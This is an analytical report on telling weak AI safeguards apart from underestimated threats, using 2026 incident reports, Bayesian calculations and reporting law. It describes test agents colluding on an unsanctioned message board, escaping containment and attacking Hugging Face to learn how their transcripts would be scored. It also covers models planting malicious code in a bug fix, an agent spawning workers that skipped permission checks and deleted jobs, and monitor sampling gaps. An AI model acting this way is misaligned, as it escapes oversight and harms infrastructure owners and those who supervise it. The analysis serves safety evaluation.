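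METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answer keys. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not do this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

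The numbers are well supported, because METR traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts and found that the dataset covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The evidence on motive is good but less direct, because it comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had to analyse most of that reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

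According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies address the root cause. That could take weeks or months. METR's six-day study did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so most of the evidence on them comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released with it.

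| Finding | What it points to |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the test without its usual filters, and its monitors of models' reasoning did not cover it | Weak containment: absent by design, and incomplete coverage |
| Agents got out of the test environment through previously unknown flaws | Weak containment: present and defeated |
| An alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier run of the test, but they let it continue | Weak containment: the detector worked, the response did not |
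| OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | Weak containment: too slow |
| Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack | Underestimated propensity |
| Serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training | Underestimated propensity |
| Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that no model had solved | Underestimated propensity, which the choice of tasks made worse |

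Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed signals, which belong under containment. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI regarded the breach as much as a failure of alignment as of security. The table supports a similarly divided verdict, but some findings are stronger than others.

The 90% figure, for example, covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, only 6% reached the board and 3.5% joined the attack. The 90% shows how readily agents followed one another once in contact, while the lower figures are closer to how an agent starting alone tends to behave.

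The choice of tasks clearly mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The formula for the probability of necessity would give 98%, but unsolved tasks also kept agents working longer, which by itself made them more likely to find the board. Without a matched control, nobody can separate the two effects.

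OpenAI also tested what its usual safeguards would have done. ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, an efficacy of over 99% per agent. But one agent was enough to start the message board. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a board without these safeguards, and one in 100,000 with them. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one starts a board would fall from near certainty to about 18%, so a 99% reduction per agent would prevent only about 82% of such incidents.

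OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Hindsight may have helped here too, because OpenAI, while reviewing the incident, had made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. And staff had let an earlier run continue after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

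Wang and colleagues recreated the start of the incident, when agents began to communicate, but not the escape. They gave 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 separate tasks and made half of them impossible by withholding a key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another version, the instructions forbade agents from messaging one another, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

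This is good evidence that agents given impossible tasks will use a channel they come across, and that hiding the channel can work better than forbidding its use. It probably understates the problem at OpenAI. The research model there had learned during training to communicate without permission, and it might have looked for a channel that nobody had listed.

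## Putting the evidence together when it conflicts

An investigation can establish how one breach happened, while red-team tests, traffic counts and group comparisons cover many attempts at once. Their results often point to different explanations. An evaluator can weigh them together by asking how strongly each explanation predicted each result. Bayes' rule turns the answers into probabilities:

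probability after the evidence ∝ probability before × chance of that evidence if the explanation is true

The evaluator multiplies the two numbers for every explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

### Updating on 2,000 blocks

At the company whose incidents rose from 20 to 60, the log should contain about 5,940 blocks if attempts tripled and about 1,940 if the filter weakened. If people only became better at noticing breaches, the number of blocks should barely have changed and could also be about 1,940.

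Suppose the log contains about 2,000 blocks. The evaluator gives that count a 1% chance if attempts tripled, because some records might be missing, and an 80% chance under each of the other two explanations. Anyone who considers more attempts as likely as a weaker filter after seeing the log must have considered more attempts 80 times as likely before seeing it.

However, the log contains only the attempts the filter recognised. Suppose attackers make 2,000 familiar attempts and 4,000 with a new technique, and the filter blocks 1,980 of the familiar ones and none of the new ones. If people notice the 20 familiar breaches and 40 of the new ones, the company again records 60 incidents and about 2,000 blocks. In this case attempts did triple, and the filter stops only a third of them.

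Two more checks can separate the remaining explanations. The company can search the first quarter's records again with the second quarter's reviewers and methods, which should reveal about 40 missed breaches if the company has become better at noticing them. It can also read a random sample of conversations that the filter did not flag. The table shows the case where the search finds nothing new and a sample of 1,000 conversations, out of about a million, contains no attempts. The starting probabilities are invented.

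| Explanation | At the start | After the log | After the new search | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Weaker filter | 25% | 45% | 78% | 92% |
| Better noticing | 25% | 45% | 4% | 5% |
| Unrecognised attempts | 5% | 9% | 16% | 0.4% |

The evaluator estimated that the search had a 5% chance of finding nothing if noticing had improved and a 90% chance otherwise. The log and the search together tripled the probability of unrecognised attempts, because both results were likely under that explanation. The audit then almost ruled that explanation out. If there had been about 4,000 hidden attempts, reviewers would have expected to find four, and the chance of finding none would have been only 1.8%, compared with 94% under the other explanations.

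The same clean audit is weak evidence against a smaller blind spot. If there were 1,000 hidden attempts, reviewers would still find none about 35% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise what the filter misses. If they would recognise only a tenth of the new attempts, perhaps because they use an AI model with the same blind spot, the final probability of unrecognised attempts is 12% instead of 0.4%. In that case, multiplying the chances as if the two methods were independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

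### A red-team test that disagrees

Suppose the company repeats last year's red-team test, and the testers again need 40 hours to get through. This result contradicts the evidence so far.

How much the result should count depends on what the testers knew. If the filter were unchanged, a result like this might have an 80% chance of occurring. If the filter had weakened, the chance might still be 30%, because attackers could be using a technique the testers never tried. The probability that the filter weakened then falls only from 92% to 83%.

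If the testers had tried every technique seen in the recent breaches, the chance that they would still need 40 hours against a weaker filter might be 5%. The same result would then lower the probability of a weaker filter to 44%. Before averaging conflicting results or taking a majority vote, an evaluator should therefore ask how each result could have occurred if the explanation it supports were false.

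### The ridge of threat and efficacy

Even an accurate count of incidents cannot by itself show whether the safeguard failed or the company underestimated the threat. If every unblocked attempt succeeds and is noticed, the expected number of incidents is A × (1 − E), where A is the number of attempts and E is the fraction the safeguard blocks. The table gives this number for several levels of threat and efficacy.

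| Attempts | 97% efficacy | 98% efficacy | 99% efficacy | 99.5% efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 6,000 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 12,000 | 360 | 240 | 120 | 60 |

A pair that predicts 40 incidents would produce 60 or more only about once in 500 quarters, so the count is strong evidence against it. But the four pairs in the grid that predict 60 explain the count equally well, so we can't use it to choose between 2,000 attempts at 97% and 12,000 at 99.5%.

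Other evidence can narrow the combinations of attempts (A) and efficacy (E) that would explain 60 breaches. A red-team test constrains efficacy. If it supports a range from 98% to 99%, the company faced between 3,000 and 6,000 attempts. A holdout measures the harm without protection, which constrains the number of attempts. A block log measures A × E, which is close to the number of attempts when efficacy is high. If the log shows 2,000 blocks, there were 2,060 attempts and efficacy was 97.1%.

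The position of the ridge depends on d, the share of breaches noticed. If people noticed only half of them, the 60 incidents imply 120 breaches, and the possible answers are the combinations of attempts and efficacy that produce 120. When nobody knows d, 2,000 blocks and 60 incidents fit anything from 2,060 attempts at 97% efficacy to 6,000 attempts at 33%. A random audit can rule out much of that range because it estimates the breaches directly, whether or not anyone noticed them at the time.

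An evaluator can also work out which measurement most needs improving. The share of attempts that get through is I ÷ (A × d), and its relative error is approximately

√(1/I + a² + n²)

where a and n are the relative errors in the number of attempts and in the share noticed. With 60 incidents, a = 20% and n = 30%, the error is about 38%. Even an unlimited number of incidents would reduce it only to 36%. Halving the uncertainty about noticing would reduce it to 28%.

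### What each explanation predicts

The evaluator can write down such predictions before collecting the evidence, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results. The table assumes that incidents have tripled. Its last column covers attackers who have become more skilled but not more numerous.

| Evidence | More attempts | Weaker filter | Better noticing | More skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
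| Blocked attempts | Triple | Fall slightly | No change | Fall slightly |
| Repeat of an earlier red-team test | Same effort needed | Less effort needed | Same effort needed | Same effort needed |
| Harms outside the safeguard's scope | Rise if all misuse is growing | No change | Rise if the same reviewers record them | May rise or become more serious |
| Other providers' incidents | Probably rise | No change | No change, unless press attention has grown | Probably rise |
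| Skill of successful attackers | No change | Falls, as beginners start to get through | No change, unless reviewers now catch subtler cases | Rises |

Several of these patterns can also have other causes. A jailbreak that works on many models also increases incidents at other providers, which looks like a larger threat. News that a filter has weakened can attract attackers, so blocks may rise along with breaches.

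The most useful test is one for which the leading explanations predict different results. If the log shows about 2,000 blocks, another provider's figures would do little to distinguish a weaker filter from better noticing, because neither explanation predicts a change in those figures. Searching the old records again would distinguish them well.

### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic made a published argument of this joint kind about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. For each type of misalignment, it breaks the risk into three factors:

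risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stopped it × share of the harm left unmitigated

The first two factors describe the threat, and the last corresponds to 1 − efficacy.

Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so the probability of known types is high, and its argument about them rests on low expected harm and likely mitigation. Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment that widely affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to exist, but considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if it does. An error in estimating the probability that it exists would matter more than it would for known types, because safeguards are less likely to mitigate the harm.

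The factors also share a premise, which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and so could not easily hide what they are doing. If that is wrong, a clean record no longer shows that misalignment is rare, and monitoring also catches less of it. Suppose the premise has a 90% chance of being right. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If it is right, hidden misalignment has a 1% probability and the safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If it is wrong, the figures are 20% and 80%. The averages are 2.9% and 17%, and their product is 0.49%. The correct figure is

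0.9 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 1.69%

Multiplying the averages would understate the risk by more than a factor of three. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

The case for mitigation assumes that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, including at least one that a monitor could detect. If the monitor reads a random share q of the traffic, the chance that it reads at least one of k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the document, gives the sampling rates. One monitor reads 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. A 95% chance of reading at least one attempt requires 11 attempts in the first case and about 1,500 in the second.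 The inference that several attempts would probably lead to detection is therefore much better supported for coding agents than for the other traffic.

Evidence about the threat also changed shortly before publication. In late July, according to the same commentary, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models that had internet access but not their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix.

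The normal safeguards were off, so these runs are better evidence of the models' propensity to cause harm than of the share of harm that safeguards would stop. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating before it had read the transcripts, though it acknowledged that its formal argument probably still supported "very low". That was a reasonable precaution, since the runs cast doubt on estimates used in that argument.

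### METR's two reviews

In October, METR published an outside assessment of the misalignment argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

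Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. These views are compatible because risk is the product of several factors, and it can be small even if the estimate of one factor is poorly supported, provided that another factor is reliably small. But if METR is right on both points, outsiders should put less trust in the same method when it is applied to a more dangerous model.

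Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they cannot search unmonitored traffic for incidents that the company missed. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that no such incidents exist.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including a private version of the report and extensive other data. It too accepted the overall rating that catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but doubted an underlying judgement, because it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

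### Acting before the cause is known

Companies often have to respond before anyone can finish this kind of analysis. In the example of the 60 incidents, the company first has to decide whether to tighten the filter while the evaluator investigates.

Suppose a stricter fraud filter would cost $20,000 a week in wrongly blocked customers. If the alarm is real, it would also prevent five frauds a week, worth $10,000 each. If the alarm is false, perhaps because new reviewers recorded harmless requests as breaches, it would prevent nothing. Tightening is worthwhile when

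probability that tightening helps × $50,000 > $20,000

so the company should act if that probability is above 40%. If each success did $1 million of harm, the threshold would be 0.4%. For severe harms, leaving a threat underestimated is usually far more expensive than tightening a sound filter for a few weeks.

Tightening a safeguard may not help even when the alarm is real, if a new jailbreak makes dangerous requests look harmless. False alarms can also reduce protection, for example when a filter stops a security team from finding and repairing flaws in its own software. That is a good reason to set an end date for the stricter setting and review it when the evidence arrives.

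Changing the filter also changes the evidence, so the company should save its logs before the change and keep the old setting running in log-only mode afterward. The evaluator can then compare activity from before and after the change under the same setting.

Some measures work whichever explanation turns out to be right. The table gives the expected number of breaches in the next quarter.

| Measure | If the filter weakened (2,000 attempts, 97%) | If attempts rose (6,000 attempts, 99%) |
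|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Restore the filter to 99% | 20 | 60 |
| Add a separate check that stops half of what gets through | 30 | 30 |
| Limit new accounts, which halves attempts | 30 | 30 |

Restoring the filter is the best choice if it has weakened, but is otherwise useless. Limiting accounts and adding a separate check each halve the breaches whether or not the filter has weakened, so either is a good first step while the cause is uncertain. However, limiting accounts inconveniences legitimate customers, and the separate check helps only if the technique that gets past the filter doesn't also get past the check.

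Anthropic took a step of this kind after an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on one of its internal clusters. According to the cybersecurity commentary, old instructions had led the main agent to start others that skipped permission checks, and no monitoring covered them. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this without a monitoring record, so the question about the threat remains open. It now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented agents from skipping the checks, and these are useful whether the agent was careless or had harmful aims. Monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

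UK AISI recommends planning for both new jailbreaks and growing numbers of attackers. The developer keeps updating its risk estimate, for example with results from continuous testing or a jailbreak bounty. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the deployment, even if nobody has determined the cause.

### What regulators would learn from an incident report

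Governments now require some incident reports, which could in principle supply the missing figures. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety commitments that AI companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

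ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code sets reporting deadlines, for example when a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the code, companies should also report much of what someone investigating a single incident would want, including the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and a root cause analysis that covers any failure or circumvention of safeguards. They should add relevant patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

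A report that followed the code closely could therefore show whether a safeguard was absent, evaded or too slow. It might also include some blocked attempts, if the company counts them as near misses. But the code does not require the company to report how many attempts or blocks there were in the period, or what share of breaches its detectors catch. Without those figures, readers can learn little from the report about how often the safeguard works.

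The records also have to exist before anything goes wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidance on serious incidents warns that relevant information is often scattered and easily lost by the time a provider learns of an incident, so it expects providers to track that information in advance. The guidance also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage fuller reports.

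California's *SB 53* requires less. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can too. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include the number of attempts or blocks, a detection rate, or whether a safeguard failed, though the description might mention a failure.

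Outsiders will see even less than the office does because, as CalMatters (2025) reports, the law's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If one year's report covers 20 incidents and the next covers 60, legislators will face the same ambiguity as the company in the example, with fewer ways to resolve it.

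Each report would be more useful if the developer added the number of blocks in the previous quarter, an estimate of missed attempts and the method behind it, and the latest red-team result for the version that was running. Regulators would also have to set a common unit for counting attempts.
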